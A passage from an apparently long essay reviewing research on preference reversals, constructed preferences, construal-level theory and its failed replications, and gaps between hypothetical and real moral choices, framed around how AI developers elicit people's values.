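Participants first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. The figure was 87% among people who had chosen the safer bet, so people's choices barely predicted which bet they would price higher. Psychologists call this pattern *preference reversal*.

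No single ranking can produce both answers. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet (*S*) over the long shot (*L*), but asks $2 for *S* and $4 for *L*. If her prices show what the bets are worth to her, she finds *S* exactly as good as $2 and *L* exactly as good as $4. With ≻ for "better than" and ~ for "as good as", her answers give:

$2 ~ *S* ≻ *L* ~ $4 ≻ $2

This implies that $2 is better than itself. A trader could exploit her by selling her *L* for $4, swapping it for *S*, which she prefers, and then buying *S* back for $2. She would be $2 poorer without playing either bet, and the trader could repeat the trades. Some participants stuck to answers like these.

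Indifference between the bets doesn't explain these results. People who valued the two bets equally might have chosen at random, but they should also have given the bets similar prices, with neither regularly priced higher.

Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, one of which was that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent and had economists run the study, but the reversals remained. Another economist put the money on a desk in front of the participants and raised the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common but did not disappear.

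To find the cause, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a third option, a sum of cash between a person's two prices. The woman in the example would choose between $3 and each of the bets. If she takes $3 over a long shot that she priced at $4, she priced it too high, judging by her own choices. Such overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Only 10% involved choices that contradicted each other, so most people's choices were consistent until they had to name a price. As Slovic and his colleagues noted, this doesn't make choice the true measure of preference, because a method can produce consistent answers and still be biased.

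Pricing seems to be slanted partly because prices and prizes are both in dollars. People start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur when no gamble is involved. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. A researcher could therefore report that these people were patient or impatient, depending on which question she had asked.

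Choosing biases answers differently, towards whatever consideration seems most important. Participants in another study compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. "It saves more lives" is a good reason for a choice and easy to defend, but filling in a number forces people to decide how much money a life is worth.

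The same thing can happen within one person. When people compared cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. Hanson might see the choice of cleaner air as an attempt to look good, and the researchers also thought people could offer nobler reasons for it. But neither the air nor the computer was further away when people chose than when they set prices, so distance can't explain the difference.

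Developers face the same problem when they decide what raters should do. A model trained on the rankings from OpenAI's exercise could differ from one trained on the scored criteria, even if everyone answered both questions honestly. Asking people directly about the price of privacy might also have produced different figures from those Zou inferred from their choices.

### How far construction goes

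People construct some preferences more than others when they answer a question. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years already knows whether she likes it. Slovic makes his claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. But his examples include jobs, homes, cars and surgery, so the claim covers many of the decisions people care about most.

Repetition can make preferences steadier. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. Experience without feedback may not be enough, since casino gamblers also reversed their preferences, though they had presumably thought about betting more than most people. It is unclear whether the traders discovered what they had wanted all along or settled on any consistent set of answers that stopped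 them losing money. Surveys about allocating kidneys or future AI assistants provide neither feedback nor penalties for inconsistency.

Some researchers have found that people form their preferences while answering much less often. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* examined people's preferences about states of health and found little sign that reflection changed them. It concludes that a minority of people may develop their preferences during elicitation, and that the effect on group averages is small. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, but a preference can survive a discussion and still depend on the form of the question. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that people share, such as a tendency to overprice long shots.

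Others argue that expressed preferences change while the underlying values stay the same. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and rate their attractiveness. The two methods sometimes produced opposite preferences, but the researchers could explain much of the pattern by assuming that people valued an apartment's features the same way in both tasks and gave the more important feature extra weight when choosing. Goldstein and Einhorn's *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) suggests that inconsistencies can arise when people translate a feeling into a price or a rating. Slovic objects that their model allows for reversals but doesn't predict the variety of effects found in other experiments. Models like these show that people could have stable values and still give inconsistent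 answers, but they don't establish that people have such values.

Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, accepts that people often construct their answers, but denies that this means they have no values or that their values can't be measured. Someone may care about wild animals but have no idea how much preventing an oil spill is worth, because she doesn't know what oil does to sea otters. She has to construct an answer by guessing, even though she already cared about the animals. Ruth may be in this position if she cares about privacy but doesn't know who can read her messages.

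The casino bets are a harder case for Baron, because the participants knew all the odds and prizes. They seem to have lacked a settled view of how much a bigger prize makes up for worse odds. The road safety study fits this too. Almost everyone already prefers more lives saved to fewer, and lower costs to higher ones, but the rate at which participants would trade one for the other changed with the question. This is a problem for AI developers, who can guess without a survey that people like both privacy and convenience, but need to know how much of one people would give up for the other.

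Basic values may be more stable than the trade-offs between them. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* makes roughly this distinction for medical decisions, between stable personal values and malleable preferences. But how people report even their basic values depends somewhat on the wording. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* found that people's answers about their life values were less consistent when the label changed, for instance from "benevolence" to "helpful, honest, forgiving". They may have held the same values throughout and read the labels differently, but a developer would still end up with two different sets of priorities.

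### Getting a constructed answer right

If Ruth had no view about the assistant before the survey, her answer can't be right by matching one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), compare the designers of such surveys to architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Payne, Bettman and Schkade, in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), extend the comparison and ask for a "building code". An architect could design many different houses for the same plot, but some would fall down. Similarly, several answers might suit Ruth equally well, but others would be mistakes because they rest on a false belief about the assistant or sacrifice something that matters more to her.

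Slovic judges an answer by how the person arrived at it: "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." He accepts that people who reason carefully could reach quite different but equally legitimate conclusions. This puts a lot of responsibility on whoever runs the process. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made the point about doctors, who explain the options to patients and then ask for consent. If the explanation helps to form the patient's preference, the doctor is no longer just respecting a choice the patient had already made. MacLean thought that doctors should influence patients knowingly and without dominating them, but he had no simple rules for doing so.

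A company that writes the permission box for a household assistant influences its users in much the same way, and it also has an interest in what they decide. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that understanding how people form preferences is as useful to advertisers and politicians as it is to counsellors. Asking Ruth afterwards whether she is happy with her decision is only a partial safeguard, because a process that can shape her decision can also shape how she feels about it.

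A better check is to ask her in two ways that ought to be equivalent and show her both answers. If they conflict, she may be able to say which one she stands by, and she will then have formed a view about the trade-off. If she can't, the developer should record that she is undecided rather than pick the more convenient answer. The assistant should then keep its access to her messages limited and easy to reverse. "Yes, but ask me next time" may have accurately described how much she had decided.

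## Whether distance and abstract wording change the values people express

Scenario writers must choose how remote to make a scenario and how abstractly to word it. The researchers who asked Ruth about a future household assistant could have asked about one arriving on Monday, and they could have asked who may read her sister's messages instead of using the word "privacy". *Construal-level theory*, which is the basis for Hanson's near and far modes, predicts that such changes affect how abstractly people think, and therefore how much weight they give to their values. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory since 1998. Recent attempts to repeat some of them with many more participants have mostly failed, and psychologists now disagree about whether the theory's most basic prediction is true.

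### From distance to abstraction

The theory measures distance from a person's direct experience of herself, here and now. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues explain in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (2015) that things can be distant from her in time, space, likelihood or social relation (how unlike her another person is). Because all four distances start from the same point, the theory predicts that they affect thinking in similar ways.

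As something gets further away, people are expected to keep its central features in mind and leave out the details, so they might think of a slice of homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust as just a dessert. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues' *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest might think about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she is more likely to think about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

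Minds might work like this because details vary from one place or decade to another, while general ideas remain useful. Soderberg and colleagues point out that a request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, but "play some music" works almost anywhere.

Researchers usually measure abstraction with the *Behavior Identification Form*, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and gives two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock", which is how a person does it, and the abstract one is "securing the house", which is why. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions she picks.

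In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 participants. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year, and the next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions. Fujita and colleagues found something similar in 2006 with 68 students in New York, who imagined moving into a flat either 3 miles away or 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles.

Psychologists often express the size of such a difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

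*d* = (average when distant − average when close) / standard deviation

Calderon and colleagues calculate that *d* was 0.92 in the experiment on time and 0.55 in the one on place. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.92 means that a person picked at random from the next-year group would score higher than one picked from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if distance made no difference.

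Besides using the form, researchers have measured how abstract people's language is. In one experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, New York University students watched a video and wrote about what they saw. Those who believed the video came from the university's campus in Florence used more abstract language than those who believed it came from Manhattan.

### From abstraction to values

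*Morality and psychological distance* argues that values and moral rules tend to be abstract and general, so people are more likely to use them when they judge or plan for distant events. This claim makes the theory relevant to value elicitation.

The theory also treats an option's desirability as part of its gist and its feasibility as a detail. Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this in 2007 by asking people how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns. When the campaigns were less likely to happen, people were more willing to join desirable ones and less willing to join convenient ones.

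Researchers call the effect of distance on abstraction the *direct effect*, and any further consequences for judgement and behaviour *downstream effects*. The theory links them in a chain:

distance → abstract thinking → more weight on values

An experimenter can vary how distant something is and see whether people's judgements change. But a change wouldn't show that abstract thinking caused it, since distance might influence judgements in some other way.

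In two experiments in *When values matter* (Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, 2009), people's values predicted their intentions for the distant future better than their intentions for the near future. In a third, values predicted their more distant intentions and feasibility predicted the nearer ones. Participants answered questions such as how many hours they would be willing to volunteer.

*Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* reports five experiments with consistent results. When participants thought about the distant future, they judged selfishness more immoral, said they would feel guiltier about it, and said they would be more likely to choose an altruistic act over a selfish one. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* applies the theory to politics, predicting that material self-interest matters more when people make judgements about the near future.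 If so, the date in a survey question about AI policy could affect how much the answers reflect respondents' principles or their own finances.

These experiments mostly measured intentions, and intending to volunteer next year requires no effort today. Values might also predict distant intentions well only because people can answer both a values questionnaire and a question about next year in general terms, without considering their schedules. A developer might therefore find that the public's stated principles closely match its answers about the future without learning what people do.

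People's values are often poor predictors of what they do, or even of what they intend to do. Overcoming Bias' *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* quotes several examples. In one, theological students were on their way to give a talk, and their values were unrelated to whether they helped someone. In another, a researcher gave people scenarios about everyday situations, and in about a quarter of them, people's values did not predict what they said they would do.

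Torelli and Kaikati (2009), in *Values as Predictors of Judgments and Behaviors*, suggested that a person's frame of mind might explain some of these failures. They found that when people were thinking abstractly, their judgements and behaviour followed their values more closely. This is evidence for the second link in the chain but not the first, because the researchers influenced people's frame of mind directly instead of making anything seem further away.

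### Harsher or more lenient

Eyal, Liberman and Trope applied the theory to moral judgement in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008). One of their cases was Haidt's story about the brother and sister. Someone thinking about it abstractly sees incest, while someone thinking concretely also notices the contraception and might be more forgiving. Distance should therefore make people judge more strictly by principle. The researchers reported that participants judged distant offences more harshly than near ones, and distant good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more favourably.

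Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to extend this finding but got the opposite result. They changed how abstractly participants were thinking with an exercise about the phrase "improve and maintain health". Some participants wrote why they would do this, then why they would do that, and so on towards increasingly general reasons. Others wrote how they would do it, then how they would do that.

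All 34 participants then judged four acts in what they thought was a separate study. The acts involved the siblings, a woman who cleaned her house with an old national flag, a neighbour who ate his dead dog, and a student who cheated in an exam. Concrete thinking made people harsher. On a scale that ran up to 5 for the harshest judgement, those who had been asking themselves "how" averaged 3.7, and those who had been asking "why" averaged 2.5.

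Gong and Medin found the same pattern when 46 students judged more familiar misconduct, such as leaving a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning. Students who had done the "why" exercise also used more abstract language when they recalled the stories, so the exercise seems to have worked. In a third experiment, 32 students judged good deeds, and those thinking concretely praised them more. Experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

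Gong and Medin then repeated one of the 2008 experiments with the original materials, translated from Hebrew, and again got results that contradicted it. Tal Eyal tried two of Gong and Medin's experiments in Israel, and the partial results leaned towards theirs but were not statistically reliable. Gong and Medin say that journal editors refused to publish their work until they had resolved the conflict. They point out that if their results had come out first, the other side would have had to resolve it. Such a policy gives the first finding on a topic a big advantage and makes the published literature look more consistent than the experiments behind it.

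Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to settle the matter with four larger studies. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but social distance did have the effect that Eyal, Liberman and Trope had reported. Gong and Medin replied in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that the results for time were puzzling, but that the "how" and "why" exercise had consistently shown harsher condemnation when people thought concretely.

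These findings are hard to fit into one causal chain. If distance makes people think abstractly, and abstract thinking makes them more lenient, people should be more lenient towards offenders who are unlike them, but they were harsher. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve abstraction, is that people make excuses for those who resemble them.

Harshness is also a poor measure of how much someone relies on her values. A person who values forgiveness might become more lenient when she thinks about her principles, and one who values loyalty to her country might become stricter about how people treat the flag. Torelli and Kaikati's finding could therefore be right even if abstract thinking makes the average judgement milder. A developer who changes the wording of a question could make the public seem stricter or more tolerant without getting answers that better reflect people's values.

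### Testing the direct effect

For a long time, the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly looked well supported. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found a "reliable and medium-sized" effect of distance, both on abstraction and on its downstream consequences. The effect appeared across different years, research groups and settings.

However, averaging many experiments gives the right answer only if the collection is complete. If researchers publish only the experiments that worked, adding more papers makes the average more precise but not more accurate. Soderberg and colleagues also looked for unpublished experiments, but no search can find them all.

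Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with methods designed to correct for selective publication. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected estimate of the direct effect was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than there should have been. Small experiments often miss even a real effect by chance, so if researchers had published everything, many more of the published results would have been negative.

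Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had earlier repeated two individual experiments on likelihood and found no effect. They used 115 and 120 participants, where the original experiments had 20 and 34.

The project they published in 2026 was much bigger, with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The team wrote and registered the code for its main analyses before collecting any data, which left less room to choose a method afterwards that gave the results it wanted. It also tested five measures of abstraction in advance and kept the Behavior Identification Form, the only one that worked as intended on a computer.

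Each participant took part in one of four experiments. The experiments on time and place closely followed the original studies by Liberman and Trope and by Fujita and colleagues. The team found no suitable original studies for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same designs. In the table, a positive number means that people chose more abstract descriptions when something was further away, as the theory predicts. The last column adjusts for some descriptions sounding more flattering than others.

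| Distance | What participants imagined | Original *d* | New *d* | New *d*, allowing for flattering descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Place | Moving to a flat near their own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person doing the activities | no original | −0.27 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend with a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | no original | 0.03 | 0.03 |

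Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and then only just. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, while those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. With a standard deviation of about 4, that gives:

*d* = (9.41 − 9.09) / 4 = 0.08

A person picked at random from the next-year group would score higher than one from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% for the original result. The effect was clear for five of the 19 activities and clearly reversed for another five.

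The effect of social distance was larger, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Participants imagined someone who was either similar to them or not. A 24-year-old British woman, for instance, might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and shared none. People chose more abstract descriptions when the person resembled them.

A reviewer of the plan had pointed out that abstract descriptions often sound nicer than concrete ones, and when Calderon and colleagues had other people rate the descriptions, the raters agreed. For example, "securing the house" makes Hannah sound responsible, while "putting a key in the lock" only describes a physical action. Once the researchers took this into account, the effect of social distance disappeared. Participants had apparently been flattering people like themselves, which adds to the suspicion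 that favouritism also explains why people morally judge those who are different from them more harshly.

Calderon and colleagues calculate that a typical earlier experiment, with about 70 participants, had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for time, and that a simple two-group experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance. A survey the size of OpenAI's, with about 1,000 people, would have roughly a 25% chance. However, an effect this small is unlikely to distort the survey's results by much.

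The team may still have chosen unrepresentative experiments to repeat. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference in Budapest, describes a project that avoided this problem by selecting 20 published studies of the theory at random. The researchers repeated them with two and a half times as many participants, 6,513 in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average effect was equivalent to a *d* of less than about 0.2.

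### The defence of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the multilab project, defends the theory and blames the way the project tested it. It argues that:

- many participants were inattentive, and some were not native speakers of the language they were reading
- some translations lost the original meaning
- the descriptions of distance were confusing or weak, or differed in how positive they sounded
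- the questions meant to check whether the distances had felt different did not check the versions that participants had seen.

The commentary also points to other evidence for the theory, including recent preregistered studies with large samples. It repeats the theoretical argument that distance should have an effect because general ideas change less over distance. It then reanalyses some of the project's data and adds a new replication, and both show an effect of distance in time. It also suggests two improvements to how journals run replications of this type.

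Inattention was a problem, as about 17% of participants could not correctly answer a question about what they had just imagined. Calderon and colleagues found that excluding these participants made little difference and left the estimate for time at 0.08, although they could then no longer rule out zero. A single multiple-choice question won't catch everyone who clicked through without reading, so inattention may still have weakened the effect, but it would have to account for a drop from 0.92 to 0.08.

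There is less evidence for the complaint about language. If poor translations had hidden the effect, it should have been stronger in some languages, particularly English. But the researchers found no sign that the results varied by language or country, or between laboratory and online participants.

The complaint about the checks is harder to dismiss. Each participant rated how distant something felt in one of the three experiments they had not taken part in, so that their earlier answers would not influence their ratings. The ratings showed, unsurprisingly, that people regard next year as much further away than tomorrow, but not that anyone kept next year in mind while choosing a description of brushing their teeth. People presumably expect to brush their teeth in much the same way next year as tomorrow.

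That criticism may apply equally to the original experiment, which used the same activities and nearly the same instructions. If these are too weak to make people think about distance, the original effect of 0.92 is even harder to explain.

The commentary's reanalysis and replication, even if correct, concern only time. Time is the one distance for which the multilab project also found an effect in the predicted direction, so the disagreement about time may be mainly over how large the effect is and when it appears. Neither finding supports the broader claim that all four distances work in the same way. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

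*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also questions the project's design and measures. It asks how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates, rather than treating the results as a success or failure for the theory. That is a good question for psychologists, but a developer who has already collected answers about the year 2049 can't wait for a revised theory before deciding whether to correct them.

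Better methods might still reveal a clearer effect of time. Calderon and colleagues mention research from 2023 suggesting that a modified method could produce larger and more reliable results. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* develops a test in which the same people consider different distances, so that differences between individuals don't obscure the comparison. Such tests should be more sensitive, but they also make the contrast easier for people to notice. Someone who sees both "tomorrow" and "next year" may treat them differently, even if she wouldn't in an ordinary survey, where she would see only one.

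### What remains of near and far

The multilab project by Calderon and colleagues measured only abstraction. It deliberately left out downstream effects, such as whether distance makes people rely more on their values. Eyal and colleagues' finding about values and distant intentions could therefore still be correct.

The theory's explanation of that finding is in much more trouble. Let *a* be the effect of distance on abstraction, in standard deviations, and let *b* be how much the weight people give to their values rises when abstraction rises by one standard deviation. In the simplest model, the part of the effect that passes through abstraction is:

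effect of distance through abstraction = *a* × *b*

If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is a generous 0.5, the resulting effect is 0.04. Even if the weight of values rose in step with abstraction, so that *b* was 1, the effect would be only 0.08. By convention, a medium-sized effect is about 0.5. So either the downstream effects are much smaller than the published studies suggest, or distance affects judgement in some other way, or the form misses the kind of abstraction that matters. The last is a real possibility because the form asks only about why and how people do things, while the theory also covers other aspects of abstraction, such as thinking in broad categories.

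Uncertainty about practical obstacles, the explanation Hanson's reader gave, is a plausible alternative. A woman deciding whether to volunteer tomorrow knows she has a dentist's appointment at three and her car is at the garage. She knows of no such obstacles on a Tuesday next autumn, so fewer practical concerns compete with her values, however abstractly or concretely she thinks. A researcher could test this by telling participants exactly what obstacles they will face next year. If uncertainty is the cause, their distant intentions should then look much more like their near ones.

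Hanson's argument in *Beware Far Values* can hold even if the direct effect fails, because it requires only that people give values too much weight in remote choices, for whatever reason. But he would lose the scientific basis for treating "far" as a single frame of mind that any kind of distance can bring about. Evidence that people are more idealistic about next year would then not show that they are more idealistic about strangers or distant countries, so he would need separate evidence for each. The same applies to a follower of Rawls who hopes that distance in general will help people judge by principle.

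When Calderon and colleagues told people to imagine events in more abstract or more concrete terms, the difference in their scores on the form was 1.42 standard deviations, nearly 18 times the effect of moving an activity from tomorrow to next year. An instruction to think abstractly is more direct than an abstract word in a question, but the result suggests that the framing of a question affects people's thinking much more than the date of the event does.

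How abstract thinking affects the values people express is less clear. Torelli and Kaikati's result suggests that it would make people's judgements reflect their own values more closely, while Gong and Medin's suggests that it would make their judgements of other people milder. Both could be true, but neither implies that people would behave differently afterwards.

In Ruth's case, then, the general word "privacy" in her first question is more likely to have changed the values she expressed than the futuristic setting of her second. If her answer about the future assistant was unreliable, that may be because she couldn't foresee what the assistant would need or how annoying its requests would be. Setting the scenario next week wouldn't help unless the researchers also told her those things.

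The experiments on likelihood are also limited because they didn't compare imagined choices with real ones. The theory treats being hypothetical as a form of distance, but the participants compared two imaginary situations, one in which a friend would probably move house and one in which he probably wouldn't. These experiments can show whether people think differently about probable and improbable events, but not how judgements about any imagined scenario change when a person actually has to make the choice.

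## Whether hypothetical answers match real choices

To find out whether people do what they say they would, researchers have to make the imagined choice real, which is simple when it involves a coffee mug but close to impossible when it involves a kidney. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, note that scientists often settle for hypothetical answers because real choices, especially distressing moral ones, would be impractical or unethical to study. The few researchers who have studied real moral choices have used electric shocks, money and missed meals as the stakes, rather than deaths.

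Answers about imagined scenarios can match real choices in two ways. The averages may agree, so that if 70% of people say they would help, about 70% do. Or the answers may sort people correctly, so that those who say they would help are more likely to do it than those who say they wouldn't, even if fewer people help than said they would. A government planning a policy needs the averages to be right, while an AI assistant serving one person needs answers that show how that person differs from others.

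### Money against a stranger's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 volunteers £20 each, which they could spend over 20 rounds to protect another person from electric shocks. Paying £1 in a round prevented the shock, paying nothing let through the strongest one, and anything in between made it milder. At the end, the volunteers could multiply the money they had left by a random number up to ten, so someone who kept everything might have gone home with £200.

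To make this convincing, the researchers had each volunteer meet the other person, feel a weak shock, and watch the person's hand react on a screen after every choice. In fact, the other person was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks in advance. Another 26 people only read a short description of the set-up and said what they would do.

The readers kept an average of £1.53. The volunteers with real money kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. The researchers had also asked 88 other people to predict how the results would change if the shocks were real, and 74% wrongly thought that people would do less harm.

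The form of the question may explain part of the gap. Readers of the description were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The average and spread of their answers are exactly what would result if two readers kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. A reader who would have paid 50p a round had no obvious way to say so, while the volunteers in the laboratory made 20 adjustable choices. The volunteers also thought they had come for a study of economic decisions, which may have made them more businesslike. FeldmanHall and colleagues doubt that this last difference could explain such a large gap, and they are probably right, but the eightfold difference is still not a sound measure of hypocrisy.

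Their second study is more useful to anyone who writes scenarios. It added three hypothetical versions, each closer to the real thing:

- 63 people read a longer and more detailed description.
- 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, with imaginary money and an imaginary victim.
- 15 people did the same after meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock.

The amount people kept rose at each step. By the last version, the researchers could no longer tell the imagined choices from the real ones.

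This is surprising, because the people in the last version were playing for imaginary money. If £200 had tempted the original volunteers away from their principles, these people should have stuck to theirs. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that a bare description leaves readers to imagine the situation for themselves, so they fall back on the rule against hurting people, while more detail brings other considerations to mind. A kidney dilemma with more detail is still hypothetical, but on this account the detail could bring people's answers much closer to their real choices.

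Another possible explanation is that people who know no one will be hurt may play for the highest score, and their answers could have ended up near the real figure by coincidence. The computer versions also let people adjust their payments, which could account for part of the change. The groups were small too, so if answers in the last version varied about as much as the real ones, a difference of £3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

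### Five mice and one

In the shock experiment, people weighed someone else's pain against their own gain, as they often do in daily life. In a trolley problem, the person deciding gains nothing and must choose between harm to one and harm to several. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version with mice.

First, 208 students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several in ten invented trolley-style dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was in danger, but the students learned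 this only afterwards. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who imagined the choice, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those who faced it in the laboratory pressed it. Students were therefore about half as likely to refrain from pressing it when the choice was real.

The answers also did not predict very well which students would press the real button. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a student saying they would press the imaginary button by 2.14, but multiplied the odds of pressing the real one by only 1.35, which a study of this size can't distinguish from no effect. For a student with an 84% chance of pressing, a factor of 1.35 would raise the chance to about 88%. Personality tests predicted real choices no better. Students with more psychopathic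 traits were more willing to sacrifice one for several in imagined scenarios, but they were no more likely to press the real button.

Students who had rated such sacrifices as more appropriate did press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable about it. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas help to explain moral thinking but are of little use for predicting behaviour.

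It is unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. In the debriefing, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, so for many of them the experiment was also partly an imagined scenario. The researchers respond that students rated their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, and that excluding the most sceptical students changed none of the main results.

### The critics and the reply

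The journal published several commentaries in 2019, with a reply by Bostyn and Roets (2019), *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* The most damaging criticism was that the experiment hadn't shown that the ratings predicted imagined choices better than real ones. The ratings clearly predicted the imagined choice and didn't clearly predict the real one, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two predictions. Bostyn and Roets accept this, and say that their experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They still think it more likely than not that the ratings are a better guide to imagined choices than to real ones.

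Even if there is a difference, timing might explain some of it. The students who imagined the mice had just rated the ten dilemmas and may have wanted to sound consistent, while the others had rated them a week or two earlier and may have forgotten their ratings.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the data using the students' ratings of how appropriate it would be *not* to sacrifice the one. They subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred, and this preference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of the real choice (*p* = 0.077, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction discards information, since a student who finds both options appalling gets the same score as one who finds both acceptable.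 That is true, but the students had to choose between the two options, so their relative preference seems a natural thing to measure. Both analyses fall well short of showing that the ratings are unrelated to conduct, but they don't suggest that the ratings are a strong guide to it either.

Plunkett and Greene also think that critics of trolley problems misunderstand their purpose. Most people approve of diverting a trolley towards one person but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it, though each act would save five. Psychologists study that contrast to learn how moral thinking works in everyone. Plunkett and Greene compare it to a visual illusion, which can reveal how sight works without measuring anyone's eyesight. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use the answers to find out what a particular person values.

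*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) describes the evidence that is hardest to fit into a simple account. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants could save five children at a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. When the choice was imaginary, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would do it. When real meals were at stake, 80% and 49% did. Participants were therefore less willing to sacrifice one child's meal when the choice was real, whereas the students in the mouse experiment had been more willing to sacrifice one mouse.

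Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, so all the children were better off whatever anyone chose. They add that the children were on another continent and would feel the effects weeks later. Any of these differences might matter. But if the direction of the gap depends on such details, it will be hard to predict for a new scenario.

Colman and colleagues also distinguish what people think they would do from what they think is right. The students with the imaginary mice had to predict whether they would press the button. A person could think it right to press but doubt that she would have the nerve. In another experiment with the orphanage meals, participants' judgements of what was right were related to what they did.

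Such judgements can change when a situation becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked people about an imaginary quiz show in which pressing a button would cost one person their winnings to protect others. More people thought it right to press the button if that person was a member of the audience than if they were a player, but this effect reversed when the researchers ran a real quiz. Judgements about the real quiz followed the same pattern as those about an imaginary runaway train, so the outlandish story was in this respect a better guide to real judgements than the realistic one.

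One explanation for such shifts is the *hot–cold empathy gap*, in which people in a calm ("cold") state misjudge how they will choose in an emotional ("hot") one. Colman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results with both mice and money, because people also overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. Someone might say they would give up £20 to avoid the guilt of hurting a stranger, then find in the laboratory that the guilt is bearable. But the theory predicts only that hot and cold choices will differ, not in which direction.

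The critics also disliked the deception. Colman and colleagues point out that students who know about the famous obedience experiments, with their fake shocks, may not believe what researchers tell them. Bostyn and Roets reply that doubt depends on how convincing the set-up is, not on whether shocks are delivered, because participants decide before they find out. Researchers can avoid deception more easily with money, because they can actually pay it. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) presents a trolley task in which the people on the tracks are other participants who stand to lose their payoffs.

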